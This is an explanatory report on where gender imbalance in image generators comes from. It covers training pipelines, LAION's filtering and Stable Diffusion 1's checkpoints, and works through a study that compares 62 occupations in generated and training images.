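# What published training data can and cannot tell us about gender bias in image generators

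## Where a gender imbalance in generated images can come from

An image generator is a model that makes an image from a written description, called a prompt. In *Beyond the Prompt*, Vandewiele, Synave and colleagues (2025) asked six image generators for portraits of nurses, and all 3,000 images showed women. When they asked for surgeons, five of the six models drew men in 92% to 100% of the images. The prompts were gender-neutral, meaning that they named an occupation but no gender.

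The remaining model, FLUX.1-dev, drew men in only 23% of its surgeon images. The share ranged from 5% when the researchers asked for a "beautiful" portrait to 67% when they asked for a "corporate" one. *Prompting Away Stereotypes?* (Raza, Powers and colleagues, 2025) found that rewording prompts to encourage diversity also had uneven effects across five models. Some produced a mix of people, some replaced one uniform group with another, and some hardly changed.

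People usually blame gender imbalance in generated images on the training data, reasoning that a model draws nurses as women because most of the nurses in its training images were women. This explanation is plausible, and researchers can partly check it for some systems. Stability AI trained the earliest versions of Stable Diffusion on public lists of image links from LAION, a German non-profit. OpenAI, which makes DALL·E, and Midjourney have published no comparable list. Even with the data, a researcher has to account for several other steps between a photograph on a web page and the picture a user sees.

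### How an image generator is built

Developers start by collecting images paired with captions. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (Taylor, Agnew and colleagues, 2026) describes how LAION's researchers compiled the 5.86 billion pairs of LAION-5B by extracting image links and their alternative text from web pages archived by Common Crawl, a US non-profit. Alternative text is a description that web authors attach to an image for people who cannot see it. Nobody wrote these captions to train a model, and a caption does not have to mention the people in the picture.

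The next step is the data filter, a rule or classifier that removes images before training. Some filters remove sexual or violent images, and others remove low-quality ones. LAION's aesthetic predictor gives each image a score for visual appeal. About 1.2 billion images with English captions in LAION-5B score 4.5 or more, but only about 625,000 score 6.5 or more, so raising the threshold from 4.5 to 6.5 removes all but about one in 2,000 of those images. Developers may also replace the captions. *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (2025) describes how a LAION subset of 39 million images was cut down further by aesthetic score and given new, structured captions. Finally, developers can weight the data so that some images count for more than others in training.

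A text encoder turns the caption into a list of numbers that the image-making part can use. Many systems use CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021 to score how well an image and a text match. *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* (Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers often reuse an existing encoder unchanged. The encoder therefore keeps whatever it learned from its own training data, which may be a different collection from the one used to train the image-making part.

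That image-making part is usually a diffusion model. During training, the developers add random noise to an image:

x_t = x_0 + σ_t ε

Here x_0 is the original image, ε is the noise and σ_t sets the amount of noise added. A network receives the noisy image and the encoded caption and learns to predict the noise. To make a new image, the program starts from pure noise and removes a little of the predicted noise at a time until a picture remains, a process called sampling. The starting noise differs from run to run, so the same prompt can produce a man one time and a woman the next. In the ideal case, a model would draw women for "engineer" exactly as often as women appear in the training images with matching captions.

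In practice most systems depart from that ideal on purpose, through guidance. At each step the network predicts the noise twice, once with the prompt y and once with an empty prompt ∅, and the program exaggerates the difference:

prediction = ε(x_t, ∅) + w [ε(x_t, y) − ε(x_t, ∅)]

When the guidance scale w is 1, the model uses its ordinary prediction for the prompt. Higher values make the images follow the prompt more closely but vary less. *Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) lists default values of 7.5 for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 4.0 for the newer FLUX.2.

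After training, developers may tune the model with a reward model, a program that scores images, often based on which images people preferred. The product may also change the user's prompt before generating an image. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes a "thinking mode" that develops a basic prompt into a final image, using web search where useful. The steps are harder to tell apart in some recent systems. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025), image generation is part of the GPT-4o model itself, so the sequence above fits Stable Diffusion better than it fits OpenAI's later products.

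### The stages at which an imbalance can enter

1. In the world, men and women hold some jobs in very unequal numbers: about 16% of US engineers are women, according to the labour statistics that Gupta and Brown (2026) use in *Newer Is Not Fairer*.
2. People choose what to photograph and post, and earlier research that Naik and Nushi (2023) summarise in *Social Biases through the Text-to-Image Generation Lens* found women in about 45% of image-search results for an occupation in which they were half the workforce.
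3. Captions link images to words, so a photograph of a woman engineer whose caption gives only her name has little effect on what the model draws for "engineer".
4. A data filter can remove more pictures of one gender than of the other.
5. Weights can make pictures of one gender count for more, even though the list of images stays the same.
6. The text encoder may place "engineer" closer to "man" than to "woman" before the diffusion model has done anything.
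7. The network may learn the commoner gender better in training, and guidance may push images further towards it in sampling.
8. Later tuning can favour whichever gender the reward model scores higher.
9. Prompt rewriting can add a gender that the user never typed.

Filtering training images can shift the gender balance in either direction. Taylor and colleagues studied the captions of images with an aesthetic score of 6.5 or more. They compared how often words appeared with how often chance would predict, using pointwise mutual information, the logarithm of the observed rate divided by the expected rate. Of all the identity terms they tested, "woman" and "women" had the highest value, while captions that mentioned men appeared less often than chance. The aesthetic filter thus favoured pictures captioned with women. OpenAI's filters against graphic and explicit images had the opposite effect.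 *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* reports that models trained on the filtered data sometimes generated more men and fewer women than models trained on the original data. Neither result concerns a particular job, and a filter could raise the share of women in a whole dataset while lowering it among the engineers.

*Stable Diffusion Exposed* (Wu, Nakashima and Garcia, 2023) compared how the text encoder represents neutral prompts and masculine and feminine versions of them. In three versions of Stable Diffusion, which use two different encoders between them, the neutral prompts were closer to the masculine versions than to the feminine ones. *LightFair* (2025) also reports that the text encoder introduces bias, and that the image-making network amplifies it.

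Guidance can enlarge an imbalance with no change to the data or the network. Suppose a model with an empty prompt draws men and women equally often, and pictures of men fit the word "engineer" 1.5 times as well as pictures of women. At a guidance scale of w = 1, the model draws 60% men. Guidance raises the factor of 1.5 to the power w, so at w = 4 the odds are about 5 to 1 and roughly 84% of the engineers are men. Real models do not follow this arithmetic exactly, but when Kim and colleagues tried 33 occupations at five guidance scales from 1 to 5, the share of women for an occupation in FLUX.2 varied by an average of 15.9 percentage points between its highest and lowest values. Most of the change happened at the low end of the scale, so users who stay near the default of 4 would see less of it.

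In FLUX.2, guidance also strengthened the real-world majority more often for jobs that mostly men hold (96% of tests) than for jobs that mostly women hold (40%). Kim and colleagues trace this difference to the model's prediction for an empty prompt, which leans towards women. Guidance subtracts that prediction, which moves the result towards men.

Bias amplification occurs when generated images depart further from an even gender split than the matching training images do. Smith and colleagues attribute it to the network, which they say exaggerates the skews in its training data. This may well be part of the cause, but a researcher who measures amplification at a single guidance setting cannot tell how much of it the network learned and how much the setting added.

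*Bias at the End of the Score* (Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues, 2026) studied reward models by adjusting an image's starting noise to raise its score, using prompts that did not mention gender. Under the reward model ImageReward, more than 39% of the images first labelled female ended up labelled male. The researchers left the image generator unchanged, so the result indicates the direction in which such a score shifts images, but not how far any company's tuning has shifted its product. The explanation is also disputed. *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference* (2026) argues that earlier audits had not separated a preference for a group of people from a preference for image fidelity.

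### Sources, proportions and causes

The claim that the training data did it runs together a question about sources, a question about proportions and a question about cause.

Data provenance covers where the images and captions came from and what developers did to them before training. *Evaluating and comparing gender bias across four text-to-image models* (2025) names Pinterest as the largest source of Stable Diffusion's training images and puts WordPress-hosted blogs at about 6.8%. OpenAI is less specific: its *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) mentions "publicly available and licensed sources", and its *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) lists the public internet, third-party partners, users and human trainers. None of this, including the list of websites, shows how many of the engineers in the training images were women, because Pinterest's images of engineers could have been mostly of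 men or mostly of women.

Training-data composition refers to proportions in the data, such as the share of women among images captioned "engineer". To measure it, someone has to find the images with matching captions and label the people in them. Counting words in captions takes much less work, but it measures only what the captions mention. Taylor and colleagues note that captions may not mention that someone is white because people treat whiteness as the default. Similarly, if captions specify gender more often for female engineers than for male engineers, a word count will miss many of the men.

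Even an exact count of the men and women in the training images would not establish what caused an imbalance in the generated ones. Suppose women make up 10% of the engineers in both. The training images could have caused the imbalance, but the text encoder also learned from the web and may have picked up the same bias independently. To separate these two possible causes, a researcher has to change one and hold the other fixed, for instance by retraining the model on altered data.

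*Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* describes a technique that OpenAI introduced "at the system level" for prompts such as "firefighter" that describe a person without specifying race or gender. Images made from such prompts afterwards therefore reflect OpenAI's correction as well as the training data.

### How researchers count gender

People in generated images have no gender identity, so researchers record perceived gender, which a human or a program assigns from appearance. Researchers usually use two categories. *Survey of Bias In Text-to-Image Generation* (Wan, Subramonian and colleagues, 2024) found that only 6 of the 36 papers it reviewed considered any others.

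Naik and Nushi had three paid workers label each image and kept only the labels on which at least two agreed. For larger sets, researchers use software such as FairFace and DeepFace, which are classifiers that estimate gender from a face. They can also use CLIP to compare the image with a text for each gender and keep the better match. In *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023) used a face detector to find images with a single face and then labelled them with CLIP. They point out that Stable Diffusion also uses CLIP, so one association inside CLIP could affect both the picture and its label.

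The software's accuracy depends heavily on the classifier and the images. Doh, Gulati and colleagues (2026), in *Aesthetics as Structural Harm*, generated faces with Stable Diffusion 2.1 from prompts that stated a gender, then checked whether the classifiers agreed with the prompt. On faces from prompts with no further adjective, FairFace was right for 97% of women and 99% of men. DeepFace was right for 99.6% of men but only 51% of women, and for 32.5% of Black women. Images from newer generators seem easier to classify. On 1,832 faces from FLUX.1-dev and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) reports 92.7% accuracy for DeepFace, 99.7% for FairFace and 99.9% for CLIP.

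Both tests assume that the people in an image have the gender given in the prompt, but image generators do not always follow the prompt. In Naik and Nushi's experiments, software labelled 24% of Stable Diffusion's images of "a female police officer" as male. Either the generator drew men or the software misread women, and we cannot tell which from the figure alone.

One-sided errors do not cancel out in a large sample. If a share p of the people are women, and a classifier recognises a fraction s of the women and a fraction t of the men, the measured share of women is:

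ps + (1 − p)(1 − t)

At its error rates on Stable Diffusion 2.1, DeepFace would label an evenly split set of faces as 74% men. Gupta and Brown used DeepFace on 8,000 images from four Stable Diffusion versions and reported that men appeared in 57.6% of the images for jobs that mostly women have held. At the same error rates, a set that was 83% women would also give 57.6%. Their images were probably easier to classify than the tightly cropped faces used to measure those error rates, since one of the two researchers checked 50 images by hand and agreed with DeepFace on 48. But a check of 50 images is weak evidence that the models reverse a stereotype.

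### Even splits, labour statistics and training data

A gender count shows bias only when compared with a reference. The simplest reference is an even split, and Seshadri, Singh and Elazar define bias as any departure from 50%. This comparison needs no outside data, but it doesn't account for the actual shares of men and women in an occupation.

Other researchers compare the images with labour statistics, usually those of the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. Naik and Nushi did so for 43 occupations. The share of women in the images was within five percentage points of the official figure for only eight occupations in DALL·E 2 and seven in Stable Diffusion. They caution that the figures describe one country, and that matching an unequal workforce does not make a model fair. It can also be hard to choose the right figure. "Cleaner", for example, covers both US janitors, about 29% of whom are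 women, and housekeeping cleaners, about 89% of whom are. Gupta and Brown used a weighted average of 46%. Their 48% for "scientist" also averages over physicists, at about 20%, and psychologists, at about 75%.

The remaining yardstick is the training data, meaning the share of women among the training images with matching captions. The choice of yardstick can reverse the verdict. Take an invented occupation in which women are 30% of the workforce and 40% of the people in the matching training images, and a model that draws women 30% of the time:

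| Yardstick | Reference share of women | Share in generated images | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even split | 50% | 30% | 20 points too low |
| Labour statistics | 30% | 30% | None |
| Training data | 40% | 30% | 10 points too low |

This model is unbiased relative to labour statistics but shows bias amplification relative to its training data, because some step after those images were collected lowered the share of women by ten points. Of the three comparisons, only the one with the training data helps to locate where an imbalance arose, and outsiders can make it only if they can inspect the developer's training images and captions.

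## Stable Diffusion 1 and LAION: what is on record about a public training set

OpenAI released CLIP but not the 400 million image–caption pairs it had trained the model on. LAION set out to build an open substitute. Its first dataset, LAION-400M, matched OpenAI's in size, and its second, LAION-5B, reached 5.85 billion pairs. The paper *LAION-5B* (Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues, 2022) documents the second dataset in enough detail for a reader to trace a picture from a web page into the dataset. Stability AI was one of the project's two sponsors.

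### How LAION chose its pairs

Common Crawl publishes a snapshot of the web roughly once a month, and recent ones cover about 3 billion pages each. LAION's volunteers searched the code of these pages for images with alternative text. They saved each image's address and text, and used a language detector to sort the texts into English, other languages and unclear cases. They then downloaded the images and discarded pairs with fewer than five characters of text or less than 5 kilobytes of image data.

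The next filter removed most of the collection. CLIP converts an image into one list of numbers and a text into another, and LAION compared the two by cosine similarity:

similarity = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

Here u is the list for the image and v is the list for the caption. The result is 1 when the two point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. In practice, even pairs that match well score far below 1. LAION discarded English pairs that scored below 0.28 and all other pairs below 0.26, using a multilingual version of CLIP for the latter. LAION-400M had a stricter cut-off of 0.3, according to Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024), in *Who's in and who's out?*. Of about 50 billion images, just under 6 billion remained, in three lists:

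- LAION-2B-en, with 2.32 billion pairs in English
- 2.26 billion pairs in more than 100 other languages, of which Russian (10.6%) and French (7.4%) were the most common
- 1.27 billion pairs with no clear language, many of them names of products and places

The detector also often gave low-confidence results for personal names. One of LAION's examples from the third list is an English headline about a singer's break-up. A photograph whose caption is mostly someone's name could therefore be left out of the English list, which supplied most of Stable Diffusion 1's training images.

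The captions vary widely. Hong and colleagues cite a survey of the million most popular websites in which 22.1% of home-page images had no alternative text, and 10.9% of those with alternative text had something uninformative such as "blank". Some web authors write alternative text for search engines. The similarity filter should remove the worst captions, but it tests only whether a caption matches its image, not whether it mentions a person's job.

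LAION's entries don't include the gender of the people shown, so researchers have to infer the share of women from the pictures or captions, as some later did for LAION-400M. Schuhmann and colleagues warned that the data would mirror society's biases, such as the correlation between gender and jobs. They advised against using any model trained on the uncurated dataset in a product.

### Which images trained which version

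The developers of Stable Diffusion 1 released it as a series of checkpoints, which are copies of the network saved at different points in training. CompVis' *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card* lists the images used to train the first four. The later *Stable Diffusion v1-5 Model Card* lists six checkpoints and gives the same training history for the first checkpoint.

| Checkpoint | Continues from | Training steps added | Images |
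|---|---|---|---|
| v1-1 | – | 237,000 | LAION-2B-en |
| | | 194,000 | LAION-High-Resolution: 170 million images of at least 1024 × 1024 pixels |
| v1-2 | v1-1 | 515,000 | Part of LAION-2B-en: at least 512 × 512 pixels, aesthetic score above 5.0, estimated watermark probability below 0.5 |
| v1-3 | v1-2 | 195,000 | Same as v1-2 |
| v1-4 | v1-2 | 225,000 | LAION-Aesthetics v2 5+ |

LAION-High-Resolution is drawn from all of LAION-5B, so some of its captions may not be in English. The records also differ slightly. Schuhmann and colleagues give 390,000 steps for the last phase of training, which matches neither v1-3 nor v1-4 in the developers' list.

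Judging by the step counts, Stable Diffusion 1 was trained on fewer images than the 2.3 billion English pairs often described as its training set. Each step used a batch of 2,048 images. If that batch size held throughout, the first phase used about 485 million images, at most 21% of LAION-2B-en. CompVis do not identify which ones. If the training program drew them at random, a gender count over all of LAION-2B-en would still give roughly the right proportions for the images used.

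For v1-4, though, an audit of the aesthetic subsets would describe more of the training than an audit of the full English list, LAION-2B-en. Of that checkpoint's 1,171,000 training steps, only the first 20% used the full list, while 740,000 later steps (63%) used images selected for their aesthetic score.

The aesthetic subsets probably also affected the empty-prompt prediction that guidance relies on. In the final phases of v1-3 and v1-4, the developers trained on these subsets with 10% of the captions blanked out, which trains the network to make that prediction. The balance of men and women in the subsets could therefore have shifted this baseline as well as the pictures for any particular word.

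It is unclear how much the score changed that balance. LAION's original aesthetic score came from a simple statistical model built on CLIP, and Taylor and colleagues found that the ratings used to train it came mainly from English-speaking photographers and Western AI enthusiasts. Their finding that high scores favoured captions mentioning women applies to a cut-off of 6.5, which leaves about 625,000 images. Only about 2.5% of those captions (15,706) contain "woman" or "women". Stable Diffusion's cut-off of 5 leaves about 600 million images. This lower cut-off may also favour women, but it removes far fewer images, and the strength of any effect cannot be inferred from the 6.5 result.

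CompVis also took no extra steps to remove duplicates, and observed that the model had memorised some of the repeated images. If fifty websites use the same stock photograph of a male engineer, the photograph can count fifty times in training. A researcher measuring what the model learned from should therefore count entries in the list rather than distinct pictures.

CompVis lists filters for size, watermarks and aesthetic score but none for sexual content, and it warns that LAION-5B contains adult material. LAION had tagged such images, about 3% of the total, and left it to users to remove them. The published recipe for Stable Diffusion 1 therefore has no direct counterpart to the filtering of DALL·E 2's training data, which OpenAI found caused a shift towards men.

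### Where the images came from

Within weeks of Stable Diffusion's release in August 2022, the writer Andy Baio and the programmer Simon Willison built a public search engine for part of its training data. They used a subset of 12,096,835 images with aesthetic scores of 6 or more, because it was small enough to host cheaply. Baio (2022) wrote in *Exploring 12 Million of the 2.3 Billion Images...* that the subset was about 2% of the 600 million images used for the later checkpoints and 0.5% of the English list.

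One hundred domains supplied 47% of the images. Pinterest was the largest source, with 8.5%. WordPress-hosted blogs supplied 6.8%, and Fine Art America, which sells prints and posters, supplied 5.8%. *Exploring the training data behind Stable Diffusion* (Willison, 2022) lists the counts for the five largest image servers, which belong to Pinterest, Fine Art America, the stock-photo agency 123RF, Shopify and the photo-hosting site SmugMug. Together, these servers held about 22% of the sample.

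These percentages have since been applied more broadly than the sample supports. *Evaluating and comparing gender bias across four text-to-image models* gives 6.8% as the share of Stable Diffusion's training images that came from WordPress blogs, the same as Baio's figure for his 12 million. But the mix of websites changes with the aesthetic cut-off. Taylor and colleagues found that the 25 largest domains supplied about 36% of the images that scored 4.5 or more and about 52% of those that scored 6.5 or more. Only 13 domains were in the top 25 at both cut-offs. At the higher one, sites where artists and photographers show or sell their work replaced shops and web hosts. Baio's sample probably also has a larger share of images from such sites than the set Stable Diffusion trained on.

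A domain also shows only where a file was stored. Pinterest users collect pictures from all over the web, so we can learn little from Pinterest's share about who took them. Baio found 6,292 images stored on the art site ArtStation, and another 2,740 stored elsewhere whose captions mentioned ArtStation.

Baio searched the captions for nearly 2,000 famous names and remarked that, at a glance, many of the most frequent belonged to women, but he did not attempt a full gender count. Donald Trump's name appeared nearly 11,000 times and Charlize Theron's 9,576 times. The frequency of women's names fits the finding about high aesthetic scores, but celebrity names are weak evidence about occupations.

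### Dead links and a withdrawn dataset

LAION distributed addresses and captions, and left users to download the pictures from the original websites. Schuhmann and colleagues say they can neither guarantee that the images will stay online nor provide an archive of them. Website owners delete pages, and people can ask LAION to remove links to pictures of themselves. A working address may also return a different picture from the one the developers downloaded.

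A researcher who downloads the images today therefore gets only those that are still available, and some kinds of image may have disappeared more often than others. Suppose 1,000 training images had the caption "engineer", and 200 showed women and 800 showed men. If 40% of the women's pictures and 20% of the men's have since disappeared, the researcher will find 120 women among the 760 remaining images, or 16%, while the developers' set had 20%. Nobody can correct for this without knowing which pictures disappeared.

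Audits of captions avoid the problem because LAION's own files contain the text. LAION also released the lists of numbers that CLIP computed for the images. Anyone with a copy could use them to estimate the gender of people in pictures that are no longer online, although every label would depend on CLIP.

Hendrix (2023) reports in *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data* that the Stanford Internet Observatory had detected more than 1,000 verified instances of child sexual abuse imagery in LAION-5B. The observatory published its report on 20 December 2023, and LAION took the dataset offline that month. Willison marked the search engine for the 12 million images as unavailable the day the report came out, without giving a reason. Outsiders lost the easiest way to look up a word and see which training images went with it.

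LAION released a cleaned version in 2024. Researchers who copied the original lists before the withdrawal can still use them, but others need the cleaned version or someone else's copy. Because LAION removed some links, an audit of the cleaned version cannot exactly repeat an audit of the original. Removing a few thousand links would hardly change a gender count over billions of pairs, though, and dead links are probably a larger source of error.

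Taylor and colleagues published their analysis of about 1.2 billion LAION captions and scores in 2026, more than two years after the withdrawal. Their gender comparison did not require the pictures, but an audit that labels the people in the images needs either a set of pictures downloaded years ago or a way to deal with the missing ones.

### The unpublished dataset behind the public one

Even a complete copy of LAION-5B would not contain all the data that shaped Stable Diffusion 1. The model's text encoder is OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L/14, which the developers kept fixed while they trained the rest of the network. LAION had used a smaller version of CLIP, ViT-B/32, to select its image–text pairs. OpenAI trained both versions on WebImageText, a collection of 400 million English image–text pairs that it gathered with 500,000 web queries and never released. Schuhmann and colleagues acknowledge that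 the bias CLIP introduced into LAION is hard to assess because this collection is not public.

CLIP entered the process at several points:

1. LAION used it to decide which pairs matched well enough to keep.
2. LAION's aesthetic and watermark scores, which the developers used to choose images for the later checkpoints, build on CLIP's numerical description of each picture.
3. Stable Diffusion uses CLIP's text encoder to convert the user's prompt.

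This overlap makes it even harder to separate the influence of the training images from that of the text encoder. If CLIP associates "engineer" more strongly with men, LAION's filter might discard more of the images of women captioned "engineer", while the text encoder makes generated engineers more likely to be men. The training images and the generated images would then be similar partly because CLIP influenced both.

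Replacing CLIP with an open model does not fully solve this. LAION's contributors and others have trained open versions of CLIP on LAION's lists, but OpenAI's model had already selected the pairs in those lists. Hong and colleagues suggest that filtering with CLIP may in effect reproduce the make-up of CLIP's own training data, by keeping pairs that resemble the most common ones in that data. They add that nobody can confirm this while the data remains unpublished.

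### What CLIP filtering removes

Comparing the pairs that LAION kept with those it discarded would directly measure the filter's effect on gender, but LAION did not save the discarded pairs. Hong and colleagues instead studied DataComp, a research benchmark whose creators collected images and alternative text from Common Crawl in much the same way and published the pool without CLIP filtering.

They took the small version of this pool, with 12.8 million pairs, and kept the 30% with the highest CLIP similarity, as the benchmark's creators had done. That left 3.84 million pairs. They then calculated the pass rate for each group of people, the percentage of its pairs that the filter kept.

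To measure perceived gender, the researchers ran 100,000 images through Amazon Rekognition, a commercial face-analysis service. It detected faces in about 18,000, and the researchers analysed the roughly 11,000 that contained a single face. There were 42.1% more images labelled male than female before filtering and 63.9% more afterwards, so the share labelled female fell from about 41% to 38%. The pass rate was 3.8 percentage points higher for images labelled male than for those labelled female.

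The change in the share follows from the two pass rates. If women are a share p of the images before filtering, and the filter keeps a fraction f of the women's pictures and a fraction m of the men's, their share afterwards is:

pf / [pf + (1 − p)m]

The filter's effect on gender balance depends only on the ratio of the rate at which it keeps men's pictures to the rate at which it keeps women's. In these data, that ratio was about 1.15. To reduce the share of women in an occupation from 40% to 20%, the ratio would have to be about 2.7. A filter with the average effect that Hong and colleagues measured could add a few percentage points to an imbalance, but it could not turn a balanced set of engineers into one that is nearly all men.

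But particular occupations might differ from the average. Hong and colleagues cite earlier research in which CLIP matched pictures of men with "executive" and "doctor" more often than it did pictures of women. A photograph of a female doctor could therefore score slightly lower than a similar photograph of a man with the same caption, which would be enough to exclude it if it were close to the cut-off. The 11,000 faces pool people of every kind, so they cannot show how large this effect is for doctors, or whether it is reversed for nurses.

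Among people who appeared to be under 20, pictures labelled female were more numerous and more likely to pass than pictures labelled male, but both patterns reversed among people who appeared older. Since most people photographed at work are adults, the overall gap may understate the loss of women from pictures of jobs.

Hong and colleagues repeated the gender count with a second method, which compared CLIP's numerical description of each face with those of people in the Chicago Face Database, who had stated their own gender. The filter kept 608 of 2,444 images in the female group (24.9%) and 847 of 3,070 in the male group (27.6%). The 2.7-point gap is in the same direction as in the first count, but with samples of this size the true gap could plausibly be from about 0.4 to 5 points. This method also uses CLIP to label gender, so it is not fully independent of the filter.

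The result for captions was different. Of the pairs whose text mentioned "woman" or "women", 61% passed, compared with 48% of all English pairs and 30% of pairs overall. A word count alone would have suggested that the filter strongly favoured women. This is consistent with the result for faces, because a caption with the word "woman" usually describes what is in the photograph, and CLIP tends to score such a caption above a product code or a list of search terms. Pictures of women whose captions do not mention them lack this advantage.

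The filter also changed which words appeared alongside each gender. Hong and colleagues found that captions containing "queen", "girl" or "valentines" passed more often when they mentioned women, while captions containing "technology", "career" or "person" passed more often when they mentioned men. For an image generator, these pairings could matter more than the overall share, because they affect which gender appears with a given word in the training data. These examples were chosen from many common words because they had the widest gaps, however, and some of the gaps may be due to chance.

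Stock-photo sites had the highest pass rate of any type of website, 20 percentage points above the next. Agencies sell staged pictures with literal captions, which suits a filter that selects pictures closely matching their captions. If many of LAION's pictures captioned "nurse" or "engineer" came from these agencies, the gender balance for those words partly reflects whom the agencies' photographers chose to photograph.

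Hong and colleagues caution that pictures of men may come more often from websites that write good alternative text, in which case they would pass more often even through a filter with no gender bias. The differences may therefore not be due to bias in CLIP, but the filtered training set contains a smaller share of women either way.

The numbers may also differ for LAION. Keeping 30% of DataComp's pool corresponds to a cut-off of 0.281 with ViT-B/32, almost the same as the 0.28 that LAION used for English pairs with that model. But LAION kept only about 12% of its images, so the two starting pools must have differed considerably. Hong and colleagues used the larger ViT-L/14 in their audit, which may rank some pairs differently.

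The training data for Stable Diffusion's later checkpoints passed through the aesthetic filter as well as the CLIP filter. On the available evidence, CLIP filtering lowers the share of women among faces in DataComp, and a high aesthetic cut-off raises the share of LAION captions that mention women. Nobody can add these results together, because they measure different things in different datasets, and Stable Diffusion did not use that aesthetic cut-off. To measure the filters' combined effect, a researcher would have to go back to Common Crawl's old snapshots, download whatever images are still online and run both filters again.

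## Sixty-two occupations compared in Stable Diffusion and its training data

Because LAION published its captions and image links, outsiders can compare Stable Diffusion 1's pictures of an occupation with the training images for that occupation. *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* (Seshadri, Singh and Elazar, released in 2023 and published at NAACL 2024) makes this comparison for 62 occupations. The model seemed to exaggerate the gender imbalance in its training data by an average of 12.57 percentage points. The gap shrank to 4.35 points when the researchers used only training images whose captions resembled their prompts and did not mention gender.

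### How the researchers matched the images

The researchers tested versions 1.4 and 1.5 of Stable Diffusion with four gender-neutral prompts, filling in the name of each occupation:

1. "A photo of the face of a/an ..."
2. "A portrait photo of a/an ..."
3. "A photo of a/an ... smiling"
4. "A photo of a/an ... at work"

The researchers generated 500 images for each combination of prompt and occupation, or 124,000 per version of Stable Diffusion, at the default guidance scale. The occupations included CEO, mechanic, nurse and dietitian.

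To find training images, the researchers searched LAION's captions for the name of each occupation and took a random sample of 500 matches. They could use only images that were still online. They also don't mention setting a minimum aesthetic score, although most of version 1.4's training steps used images selected by that score. The sample may therefore differ somewhat from the images that most influenced the model.

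The researchers used CLIP to label the single-face images in both sets and kept an image only if CLIP gave either "a photo of a woman" or "a photo of a man" a probability of at least 0.9. Seven people labelled 200 of the images, and CLIP matched the majority label on 98% of them.

### The amplification formula

For each occupation, the researchers calculated:

amplification = |G − 50| − |T − 50|

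Here G is the percentage of women in the generated images and T is the percentage in the training images. The formula compares how far each is from an even split. A positive result means the generated images are more lopsided than the training images, whether towards men or women.

In the paper's introductory example, women are 25% of the engineers in the training images and 10% of those in the generated images, so amplification is |10 − 50| − |25 − 50| = 40 − 25 = 15 points. But women are also 10% of the engineers in training images whose captions do not state a gender. Compared with those images, amplification is 40 − 40 = 0. Where captions did state a gender, women were 40% of the engineers, according to an earlier version of the paper.

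The paper's full results for engineers only partly match the example. In its tables, women make up 20.6% of the engineers in the training sample. They appear in 0% to 2.6% of version 1.4's engineer images, depending on the prompt, and the tables imply an average amplification of 19.6 points for that version. The 10% in the example fits only version 1.5 with the "face" prompt, which gave 10.6%. Even if the right reference were 10%, version 1.4 would still show about 9 points of amplification, so the correction that removes all the amplification in the example would remove only about half of it here.

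Across all occupations, version 1.4 amplified the gender imbalance by an average of 12.57 points, toward men in some occupations and toward women in others. Women were 31.2% of the technicians in the training images but at most 0.6% of those generated for any prompt, while their share of nurses rose from 88.8% to 100%.

### Why the wording of captions matters

On average, 59.5% of the captions indicated a person's gender through a word such as "woman", a pronoun or a first name. Web authors seem to mention gender more often when it is unusual for the job. Captions indicated the gender of 68% of the female mechanics but only 30% of the male mechanics. Similarly, across occupations, the more women there were in an occupation's training images, the less often captions indicated that they were women (a correlation of −0.458).

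Suppose women are a share p of the people in an occupation's training images, and captions state the gender of a fraction a of the women and a fraction b of the men. Among the images whose captions do not state a gender, the share of women is:

p(1 − a) / [p(1 − a) + (1 − p)(1 − b)]

Women were 17.6% of the mechanics in the training sample. If 68% of the images of women and 30% of the images of men had gendered captions, women would be only about 8.9% of the mechanics in the remaining images. Leaving out images with gendered captions would therefore roughly halve the figure with which the generated images are compared.

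This change makes sense because, if the web usually labels female mechanics "female mechanic" and male ones just "mechanic", a model that learned this perfectly would draw mostly men when a user types "mechanic", even though its training data included pictures of women. But the pictures labeled "female mechanic" may still have taught the model something about "mechanic", since their captions include that word, so leaving them out entirely could overcorrect.

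The average for mechanics also hides large differences between prompts. Version 1.4 drew women in 9.3% of its mechanic images on average, very close to the reference share of 8.9%, but none of the four prompts came close to that share individually. The "at work" prompt produced 35.3% women, and the other three produced less than 2% each.

Captions differ from prompts in other ways. Training captions with the word "president" often referred to the head of a company or sports association, whereas the model usually drew a national leader. To find captions closer to the prompts, the researchers used SBERT, a language model that converts sentences into lists of numbers. For each prompt, they took the 500 captions with the highest cosine similarity to it. Average similarity rose from 0.385 in the random sample to 0.704, and most of the pictures captioned "president" now showed world leaders. The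 researchers avoided CLIP for this step because its associations already influence what Stable Diffusion draws.

The two corrections reduced average amplification separately, and reduced it further together:

| Training images used for comparison | Version 1.4 | Version 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| All captions that name the occupation | 12.57 points | 12.07 points |
| Captions that do not state a gender | 8.66 | 7.97 |
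| Captions that resemble the prompt | 6.76 | 6.01 |
| Both corrections | 4.35 | 3.59 |

For version 1.4, the corrections removed about two-thirds of the original gap. The paper's title alludes to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern in a whole dataset weakens or reverses within its subgroups.

The effect of the corrections varied a lot by prompt. With both applied, amplification in version 1.4 fell from 10.24 to 1.11 points for the "face" prompt, but only from 17.57 to 8.72 for the "portrait" prompt. The remaining average amplification differed significantly from zero for "portrait" and "at work", but not for "face" and "smiling". Some of the amplification is therefore unexplained, and the word "portrait" seems to make the model produce more men in a way the chosen captions do not account for. Only 9.4% of the attorneys in its portraits were women, compared with 65.1% of those "at work".

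The corrected figures are also based on fewer images. After the researchers removed images with gendered captions from the random sample, an average of 202 per occupation remained. With a sample of that size, a measured share of 20% women has a margin of error of about 5.5 points. These errors partly cancel out in an average over dozens of occupations, but they make the corrected result for any single occupation uncertain.

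### Training captions used as prompts

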